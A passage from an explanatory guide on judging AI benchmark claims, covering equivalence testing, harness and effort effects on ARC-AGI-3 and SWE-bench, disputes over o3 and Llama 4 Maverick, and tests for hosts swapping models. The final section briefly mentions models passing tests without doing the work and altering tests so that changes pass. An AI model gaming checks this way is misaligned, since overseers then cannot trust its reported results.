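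If the tilt is real, it may have innocent causes. In Wang's model, run-to-run error accounts for about half the variance of a single run, which gives it a standard deviation of roughly 2 points on this benchmark. A developer that published the better of two runs would gain about 0.56 times that on average, or 1.1 points. Developers may also report the score from whichever prompt worked best during development, without intending to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks, and found that most of them had reported scores above their median across a range of prompts.

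Epoch AI's own method could also be the cause. If its set-up produced slightly lower scores for every model than the developers' did, all the gaps would increase together. The errors would then not be independent, and the developers' figures might be closer to what the models can do.

The comparison doesn't include the number of runs behind each developer's score, which would help show whether the average gap of +1.1 points is more than chance. If every developer had averaged eight runs and Epoch AI sixteen, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.3 points under Wang's model, and +1.1 would be clear evidence of a tilt. If the developers ran their models once each, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

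### "Not significantly different" and "the same"

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the test is too weak. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls confusing these two cases one of the most widespread misreadings in science. For example, asking a model only ten questions could appear to confirm a developer's score even if the score were wrong, because a wide range of results would be statistically compatible with it.

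An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two scores are equivalent. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. She then tries to reject two possibilities, that the true gap is above the margin and that it is below minus the margin. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she can conclude that the scores are equivalent for her purpose. This procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". She can carry it out by checking whether the 90% interval, the measured gap plus and minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely within the margin.

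Suppose a buyer decided, before seeing Epoch AI's table, that a gap of up to 5 points either way would not affect her choice of model. Only GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 have intervals that lie entirely between −5 and +5. The data are too imprecise to show whether the other five gaps are within that margin. If she had chosen a margin of 3 points, none of the eight intervals would fit within it, even though the figures and p-values would be the same.

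Testers have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one that gives the answer they want. The margin depends on what the score is for. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how large a difference would change a decision, and they accept that people will answer differently, provided that they give their reasons. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, likewise recommends setting the bounds in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest.

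AI developers rarely state in advance the margin within which they will treat two scores as equivalent. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which a developer has shrunk to make it cheaper to run, was as good as the original. None of the 16 stated a margin in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models from public records. In 145 of them the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. A compressed model with the same score as the original could therefore fail on questions that a buyer relied on the original to answer correctly.

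Proving that two scores are close takes many questions. The formula for the number needed is

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × √d / m)²

where d is the share of questions on which the two results disagree and m is the margin. The figure of 1.282 gives the test an 80% chance of success when the true gap is zero. For compressed models on GPQA, where Singh found that d is typically 4.8%, a margin of 2 points takes about 1,030 questions, more than five times as many as GPQA Diamond has. Singh's own estimate is lower, about 750, because it uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. With that many questions the test would succeed only about 60% of the time, since the gap has to pass both one-sided tests. Two single runs of a reasoning model would probably disagree more often. If d were 13%, which is what Wang's model implies at a score of 85%, the same margin would take about 2,800 questions.

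With enough data, a test can also detect a real difference that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points to decide whether a model's scores in the two languages are equivalent. A paired test detected a difference for four of the twelve models compared, but none of those differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all twelve models passed the test for equivalence within that margin.

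### When a gap needs an explanation

A tester can turn all this into a rule, as long as she writes down her margin before she compares the scores. She then works out the standard error of the gap. If she has both sets of records, she should compare them question by question. If she knows only that both sides used the same questions, the standard error of one score is a fair substitute, and if they used different questions, she should combine the two errors with the formula for separate sets. In each case she has to allow for clusters. The result falls under one of three headings:

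1. If the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin, the scores agree well enough, even if the difference is statistically detectable.
2. If it does not, and the gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors, the gap needs an explanation.
3. If neither is true, the data cannot settle the matter. She should not report that the scores agree. If her decision depends on the answer, she needs more questions or more runs.

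A tester who checks many scores should expect about one in 20 to cross the line in the second case by chance, so she should repeat the test before accusing anyone. She should also pool small gaps, as with the seven above, because gaps that consistently lean in one direction can need an explanation even when no single gap does.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was 10 points with a standard error of about 3, which gives a 90% interval from about 5 to 15. With a margin of 5 points, the gap needs an explanation. Epoch AI believes the two sides used different settings but could not identify which ones mattered, because testers often do not report the prompt and temperature.

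## Tracing a gap to the way the test was run

When a gap is too large to be due to chance, a tester should compare how the two sides ran their tests, checking the task set first, then the harness, the reasoning effort and budget, the prompts and sampling settings, and finally the scoring. The task set comes first because scores on different tasks may be impossible to compare, while the other differences only shift a score. The harness comes second because it often has the largest effect.

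### Where to look

A benchmark's tasks can change while its name stays the same. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath and removed 12 others, so scores from May and July come from substantially different tests. Leaving out a few tasks usually matters less. Testers often drop SWE-bench Verified tasks that won't run on their computers, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 484 of the original 500 as usable. GPT-5 Mini, for example, would score 59.8% on those and 59.9% on the full set.

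The harness matters most on tasks that take many steps. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-Agent harness and 33.2% with Agentless. The developer DeepSeek claimed 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, while Brand and Denain measured 33% with their own set-up. They found that some models often failed to call the tools they were given, and that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others. The programming interface that carries requests to the model can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one.

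Effort and budget determine how much work a model can do on each task. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, within a $10,000 limit. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to the foundation's announcement (quoted in Willison, 2024). But a limit affects the score only if the model reaches it. Epoch AI increased its FrontierMath budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. On SWE-bench Verified, it has seen models reach the limit only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. Before paying for longer runs, a tester can check how many runs ended at the limit.

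Prompts and sampling settings vary even on simple tests. Epoch AI compared four programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different prompt wording and that there were three default temperatures among them. In its own trials, these choices changed the score no more than rerunning the same set-up did. They can matter more on multi-step tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Epoch AI tells the model not to change the existing tests, because the original tests decide the score. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match, and the scoring program would reject a correct fix.

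If the tester has kept the model's answers, scoring is the easiest difference to check, because she can mark them again under the other side's rule without rerunning the model. She also needs to know how each side counted failed attempts. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4, connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems. Epoch AI generally marked such problems wrong, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem, but would have scored 19% if it had also solved those eight.

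### Changing one thing at a time

A tester should first check that she can reproduce a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own coding harness and reproduced the score OpenAI had reported. The tester can then move towards her own set-up one setting at a time and see where the score changes.

If she changes several settings together, she learns only their combined effect. On the same day in February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, software environments and token limits (a token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes) for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. This was a reasonable way to improve the test, but readers can't tell from it which changes raised the scores.

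Changing one setting at a time can also mislead, because settings interact. The two tests of Larch-2 that gave 72% and 61% differed in both effort and tools. Suppose the testers also run the two missing combinations, and repeat everything often enough to ignore chance:

| | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 61% | 71% |
| High effort | 69% | 72% |

Adding the calculator first raises the score from 61% to 71%, and high effort then adds only one point. Raising the effort first adds eight points, and the calculator then adds three. The calculator therefore appears to explain nearly the whole gap when it is added first, but only about a quarter when it is added second. Larch-2 needs either a calculator or more time to get its sums right, and gains little from having both.

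Testing every combination of two settings with two options each takes four runs, but with five such settings it takes 32. It is usually enough to change each setting alone, then run every combination of the two or three with the largest effects. This can miss a pair of settings that have an effect only when changed together, so any pair that testers have reason to suspect is also worth testing.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

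A recent dispute about harnesses concerns ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of interactive puzzle games. A model sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the scorer takes each level the model completes, divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. Unfinished levels get nothing, and later levels count for more.

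Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and describes what the foundation learned from reading 160 records of play. That analysis prompted OpenAI to read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and it published the results in July 2026 as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*.

OpenAI concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness. After every action, the official harness discarded the private reasoning that the model produces before it replies. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

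OpenAI then ran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and compaction summarises a long record instead of cutting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 25 games. A score between 0% and 100% can vary no more than an all-or-nothing score with the same average, so the formula for right-or-wrong questions gives an upper limit on the standard error. If the two runs are independent, that limit is 11.9 points for this gap, which is more than twice as large. But OpenAI turned on both settings together and published only one combined score. It describes how each setting helped, but measuring their separate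 effects would have taken two more runs, each with only one setting on.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The official score comes from the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps back for testing commercial models, so the two scores differ in both task set and harness. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which suggests that the public games are easier. The foundation describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in ARC Prize's testing policy.

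### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI launched Astra in September, the foundation ran it on the semi-private games in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between requests, in a form that the foundation cannot read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each effort level:

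| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

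The effect of effort depends heavily on the harness. Across effort settings, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. A tester who had varied effort in only one harness would have concluded that it matters a lot or hardly at all, depending on which harness they used.

The effects of reasoning effort and harness can't simply be added together. With the Standard harness and no reasoning, the score was 35.2%. Raising the effort to max adds 27.5 points, while switching to the Provider Adapter instead adds 61.5. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would give an impossible score of 124.2%; the actual score was 98.6%. The interaction is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 97% has almost no room to improve. On harder games, effort might matter in the Provider Adapter too.

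In the Standard harness, the model unexpectedly scored 17.7 points higher with no reasoning than at low effort. Each score is from a single run of 55 games, but by the same calculation as for GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap is more than two standard errors. This is possibly because a model with private reasoning turned off has to put all its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness can carry forward. At low effort, some of that working may be private and lost. The foundation hasn't tested this explanation, but anyone with the replays could start by comparing the notes at the two levels.

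Astra probably scored 62.7% because it left many games unfinished, although under the scoring rule it could also have got that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline (1/1.26² is about 0.63). Across the public and semi-private games and all effort levels, Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses 167 times. If the foundation ran all 80 games at all six effort levels, there were 480 opportunities. Astra almost certainly solved nearly all of them with the Provider Adapter, so it probably solved only about a third with the Standard harness. In the 167 cases solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the Provider Adapter.

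These savings help explain why the runs that scored better also cost less. In both harnesses, the max setting cost least, presumably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer steps. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in the foundation's policy for a semi-private run, so a reader can't rely on the policy to find the budget.

The table probably also explains a change OpenAI made before launch. A draft it sent to Fortune listed Astra's score as 98.6%, the foundation's result for max effort. The published page lists 99.9%, its result for high effort. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort, so it may have switched to the highest number in the column. The 1.3-point difference is small enough to be chance.

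### A common harness or the developer's own

The foundation wants to measure how well a model handles problems nobody prepared it for. Differences in scores come from the models if they all get the same instructions and interface, but if developers can add their own software, the scores also depend on their engineers' skill. The human testers had no training on the games, strategy advice or outside tools, and the foundation argues that a truly general AI system should manage without them too.

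The ARC Prize Foundation has some evidence that specialised harnesses give misleading results. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. A score from the first game alone would have been a very poor guide to how the model would do on unfamiliar games.

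OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex keep that reasoning. A test that discards it measures the model in a condition that users of those products don't encounter. Developers who build on OpenAI's interface can turn on the same settings. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models using evaluations that match real use, and it has found other low public scores caused by generic harnesses dropping the reasoning.

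A common harness can still favour some models over others, because any fixed interface suits models trained to use a similar one. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, the official comparison was unfair to OpenAI even though the harness looked the same for everyone.

The Duke result is good evidence against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but it has little bearing on retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses for all kinds of work. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, similarly ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that are available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons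 less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

OpenAI's position also has a weakness, because its users do not all get the same harness. A company that builds its own software without retained reasoning may get results closer to the Standard score. On its launch page, OpenAI warned that compaction can lose details and announced that Codex would soon give Astra searchable notes and earlier records by default. The Provider Adapter result is probably a better guide to Codex than the Standard result, but neither test used that feature.

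Both scores are useful for different purposes. The Standard score shows how Astra compares with other models when all of them have the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the features that OpenAI built for it, which is more relevant to a customer who will use those features. The foundation now publishes both, with labels. Problems arise when someone compares a score of one kind with a score of the other:

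| Scores | What differs | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Astra 62.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% | The model | Astra's advantage in the Standard harness |
| Astra 98.6%, Astra 62.7% | The harness | Astra's gain from OpenAI's features at max effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol 38.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 13.3% | Two settings | Their combined effect on the public games |
| Astra 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% | The model and the harness | A mixture of both effects |
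| GPT-5.6 Sol 38.3%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% | The model, the harness and the games | A mixture of all three effects |

OpenAI's launch page put Astra's score of 99.9% next to the two older models' scores of 7.8% and 30.2%. A footnote disclosed Astra's harness but not that the other scores came from a different one. Many news reports repeated the comparison, including one from TNW. Its later correction, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which still makes Astra's score eight times as high.

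Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is less certain when each model has a harness that suits it. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. Opus 5's 30.2% is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with help, and the same is true of Astra's 62.7%.

### Two older disputes

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath, when most rivals scored around 2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI had taken no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only suggest causes for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computation. It had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

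The evidence for more computation is the strongest. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's published results from December also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, even though OpenAI got it by testing a pre-release model on the older problems. The match suggests that the other differences either had little effect at ordinary levels of computation or cancelled each other out.

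The change in problems could explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set kept all 180 and o3 failed all 110 added problems, it would have scored 15.5%, still well above 10%. Epoch AI has not confirmed that the later set kept all 180.

The model had changed as well. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested o3 before its release, and in a post quoted by Business Ghana it said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version did significantly worse on the foundation's puzzles. Nobody has published a test of both versions on FrontierMath under the same conditions, so the effect of the change on that score is unknown.

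A similar gap appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI claimed 32% when it prompted the model to use a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11%. Epoch AI suggested that differences in the harness, the computation and the problems might explain the gap, as it had for o3. It did not suggest that the two had tested different models, which makes it more plausible that test conditions alone could produce a gap as large as o3's.

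The dispute over OpenAI's o1 is mainly about the harness. OpenAI reported that the model solved 48.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got about 30%. With 500 tasks, chance cannot plausibly explain a 19-point gap. The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general* reports that OpenAI used Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed procedure. Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model choose how to proceed.

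The use of different harnesses is documented, and Brand and Denain's figures show that a change of harness can move a score this much. They found a gap of more than 24 points for DeepSeek's R1-0528 between Agentless and their own set-up. The harness is therefore the likely cause of o1's gap, but confirming this would require running o1 in both harnesses with everything else the same.

Cuadron also suspected that the fixed procedure favours models that have memorised solutions, but he offered no direct test of this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, so some memorisation is plausible. However, memorised solutions could raise o1's score in either harness, so they would explain the gap only if they helped more in Agentless than in OpenHands.

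## Checking that the tested model is the one on sale

If differences in how the tests were run don't explain a gap in results, the two sides may have tested different models with the same name, such as the two versions of OpenAI's o3.

A developer can publish scores for a checkpoint it never releases, or for a variant tuned to one leaderboard. It can also add safeguards after the test, so that the product refuses tasks the tested version completed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but many customers rent the model from a hosting company. The host may compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, or run them with faulty software. Developers and hosts can both update a service after the test without telling anyone. They can also pass some requests to another model to save money or, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai,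 Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes, because the requested model is busy.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417, which put it second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison, credited the score to an "experimental chat version". Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, pointed out that this was not the model Meta had made publicly available.

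LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd.

The fall of 30 places does not show how much worse the released version was, because neighbouring models often have very close scores. On LMArena's Elo scale, a model that leads by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of direct comparisons, which is 51% for a 10-point lead and 64% for a 100-point lead. A buyer therefore learns more from the difference in scores than from the ranks.

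Critics accused Meta of using a special variant, of choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark, and of training on test items. The evidence differs greatly from one allegation to the next.

Meta's own announcement shows that it used a special variant on LMArena, but whether this was deceptive is still disputed. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta did not point out that the result did not apply to the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena changed its policies as a result. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores by publishing results from an internal version, though for LMArena the only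 part still open to argument is whether the boost was artificial.

The main evidence that Meta chose a different checkpoint for each benchmark comes from Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was senior enough to have known, but he was leaving and critical of the company. The quoted words don't identify the models or the benchmarks, and they would be true even if Meta had used the experimental version for LMArena and the released one for everything else.

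Meta's reported score on GPQA Diamond was close enough to Epoch AI's that using a special checkpoint probably couldn't have added ten points. It could have added a few, partly because luck inflates the best of several scores.

The allegation that Meta trained on test items has the weakest support. It began as an online rumour, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied it. LeCun does not mention it in his quoted remarks. The fall on LMArena is not evidence for it either, because voters write their own prompts and there is no answer key to memorise.

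### The same weights at different hosts

A buyer can avoid doubts about unreleased versions by downloading an open-weight model, but if she rents the model she must trust the host to run it properly. Epoch AI tested how much the host matters by running several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and keeping everything else the same. The models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at three effort levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged four runs for each host. It retried failed requests up to three times and marked the question wrong if they still failed.

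All the models' scores varied with the host, some much more than others. Epoch AI considers the host the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. But a gap of less than 3 points between two hosts could easily be chance. If a single run has an error of about 2 points, as Wang's model implies for this benchmark, the gap between two four-run averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

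Many of the faults came from how the model was served, not from its weights. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the advertised maximum length. Others had a maximum that was too low for the test. Because gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to attempt GPQA Diamond properly, Epoch AI dropped the hosts that allowed fewer. When OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, sent them to Amazon Bedrock, the effort setting did not pass through correctly. The model performed the same at all three effort levels, so a buyer who tested it only on that route would have concluded that effort made no difference.

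Because Epoch AI marked failed requests as wrong answers, its scores combine how well a host runs the model with how often the host is available. A buyer should count failed requests and wrong answers separately, since her software can repeat a failed request but she may never notice a wrong answer. She should also be wary of recent releases. Hosts ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, probably because they'd had less time to fix bugs.

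Moonshot AI found similar problems when users complained of low scores from its Kimi models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the complaints to wrong sampling settings. The company also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts, so it published a set of checks called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The first checks confirm that the host enforces the right settings. Later ones cover images, tool use and long mathematical answers. The long answers can reveal damage from compressing the model that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

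The tool-use check replays a fixed set of prompts. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* says the check compares the host's tool calls and reasons for ending each answer with those of Moonshot AI's official service. In results reproduced in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the official service made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no formatting errors. The author then ran Kimi K2 with vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, and called the first results "broken". Moonshot AI competes with the hosts it checks, so a buyer should run the public checks herself rather than rely only on the leaderboard Moonshot AI plans to publish.

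### Testing whether two services run the same model

Matching benchmark scores are weak evidence that two services run the same model. Cai and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 77.8% after compression. Asking the model to identify itself is no better, because a host can add a hidden instruction to give another name, and models rarely answered correctly when asked about their size or compression.

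Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare the whole range of answers that two services give. Suppose Larch had published the weights of Larch-2 and a buyer wanted to check a host that offers the model. She would proceed as follows:

1. She chooses 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from the official weights and ten from the host, using the same settings for both.
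2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, she calculates the share of positions at which both have the same character.
3. She averages this similarity over pairs from the official weights (A), pairs from the host (B), and mixed pairs with one answer from each (C).
4. She calculates A + B − 2C. If both run the same model, mixed pairs should be about as similar as the others, and the result should be close to zero.
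5. She shuffles the answers at random between the two groups and recalculates the result 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

If A is 0.12, B is 0.16 and C is 0.11, the result is 0.06. If only four of the 1,000 shuffles reach 0.06, the p-value is 0.004, and the host's answers almost certainly come from a different distribution.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, this test detected compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It detected about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family and all other swaps between different models.

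Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine hosts that offered four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per service, chance would produce fewer than one failure on average. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

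A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not that they are worse or that the host is dishonest. On a set of programming tasks, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. One of Perplexity's services was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, an entirely different model, but a changed setting could have caused this.

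### What an identity test can miss

Passing the test does not prove that the host runs the right model, because the test can miss compression. In their Berkeley audit, Cai and colleagues found that it detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time. *Model Equality Testing* reports a detection rate of 77.4%, but that figure also includes watermarking and stronger compression. Part of the gap may also come from how each study calculated p-values. Cai and colleagues shuffled the existing answers, while *Model Equality Testing* drew fresh samples from the reference model, which can make the test more sensitive.

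A host can also hide a substitution by making it for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with answers from a compressed copy, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest host by chance. A host could also recognise an audit, for instance from repeated prompts or well-known benchmark questions, and send only the audit's requests to the real model.

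*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for partial substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model herself and scores each of the host's answers by how unlikely that model was to produce it. An honest host's temperature or other settings tend to shift all the scores in the same direction, so the auditor first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. She then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test flags a host if more than seven out of 200 answers exceed that limit.

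When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, this method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary hosting services. But it almost never caught one deployment of the previous Qwen release when the answers were long, and it missed heavily compressed copies when the answers were short. It also usually flagged a host that openly adds its own instructions to every request. A buyer should therefore ask a flagged host about its settings before alleging fraud.

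Both methods need a reference, but only the developer and its partners have the weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. A buyer can still compare a reseller's service with the developer's own, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) does for unofficial sellers. One seller's models, sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, both gave answers that differed detectably from OpenAI's. This kind of comparison can't show whether the developer's own service runs the checkpoint that produced its published scores.

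A cooperative host can offer stronger proof by running the model in a secure area of the processor, which produces evidence of the software and weights in use. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced output by less than 3% in a trial with 64 simultaneous requests.

### Checks on delivery and after each update

Silent updates are easier to test for than a wrong model supplied on the first day, because the buyer can compare the service's new answers with its earlier ones, even if the model is closed. Gao and colleagues gave a small Llama model a little extra training on computer code, then tested it on continuing Wikipedia paragraphs. Their test detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps. An update aimed at one skill can therefore change a model's answers on unrelated tasks, and a modest set of saved answers has a fair chance of revealing it.

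A buyer can combine these methods in five checks:

1. **Ask what is on sale.** Before paying, she gets the exact version, the precision of the weights, the host and the active safeguards in writing. She also asks whether the service ever passes requests to another model. Contract terms on updates can make the answers binding.
2. **Check that the settings work.** She sends the same hard questions at low and high effort and compares the tokens used. She also requests an answer close to the advertised maximum length, to see whether the service cuts it off.
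3. **Repeat a published test.** She uses the developer's stated settings and applies the rule for deciding whether a gap needs an explanation. She counts wrong answers, refusals and failed requests separately, because many refusals suggest added safeguards and many failures suggest a problem at the host.
4. **Save a baseline.** She stores ten answers to each of 25 prompts from her own work, along with the date and settings. If she has a trustworthy reference, she runs the identity test against it straight away. To look for partial substitution in an open model, she also needs about 200 varied prompts.
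5. **Test again.** She repeats the identity test after each announced update and at regular intervals in between. If it finds a change, she reruns a set of graded tasks from her own work to see whether the change matters.

The more often a buyer tests, the stricter her threshold should be. If she tests every week, she should expect two or three false alarms a year at the 5% level and about one every two years at the 1% level. She will also miss more real changes at the stricter level, but she can offset this by saving more answers per prompt.

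## Checking the test itself for wrong answers, leaks and cheating

If a test is flawed, two testers can run the same model in the same way, count its marks correctly and still both publish a misleading score. The marking may be wrong, the model may have seen the answers in training, or it may have found a way to pass without doing the work. Such flaws can also make the testers' scores disagree. For example, if one tester blocks internet access and the other doesn't, only the second score will include answers the model looked up.

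### Tests that reject right answers or accept wrong ones

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The public version of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from real software projects. The model gets a written description of a change, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

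The audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 faulty tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 faulty ones, or 34.1%. The two reviews overlapped on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. Neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so both counts may be too low.

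Some of the best model's passes must have been on faulty tasks. Its score of 80.3% is about 587 passes out of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are faulty, 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on faulty tasks. Using the engineers' count of faulty tasks, the minimum is 105.

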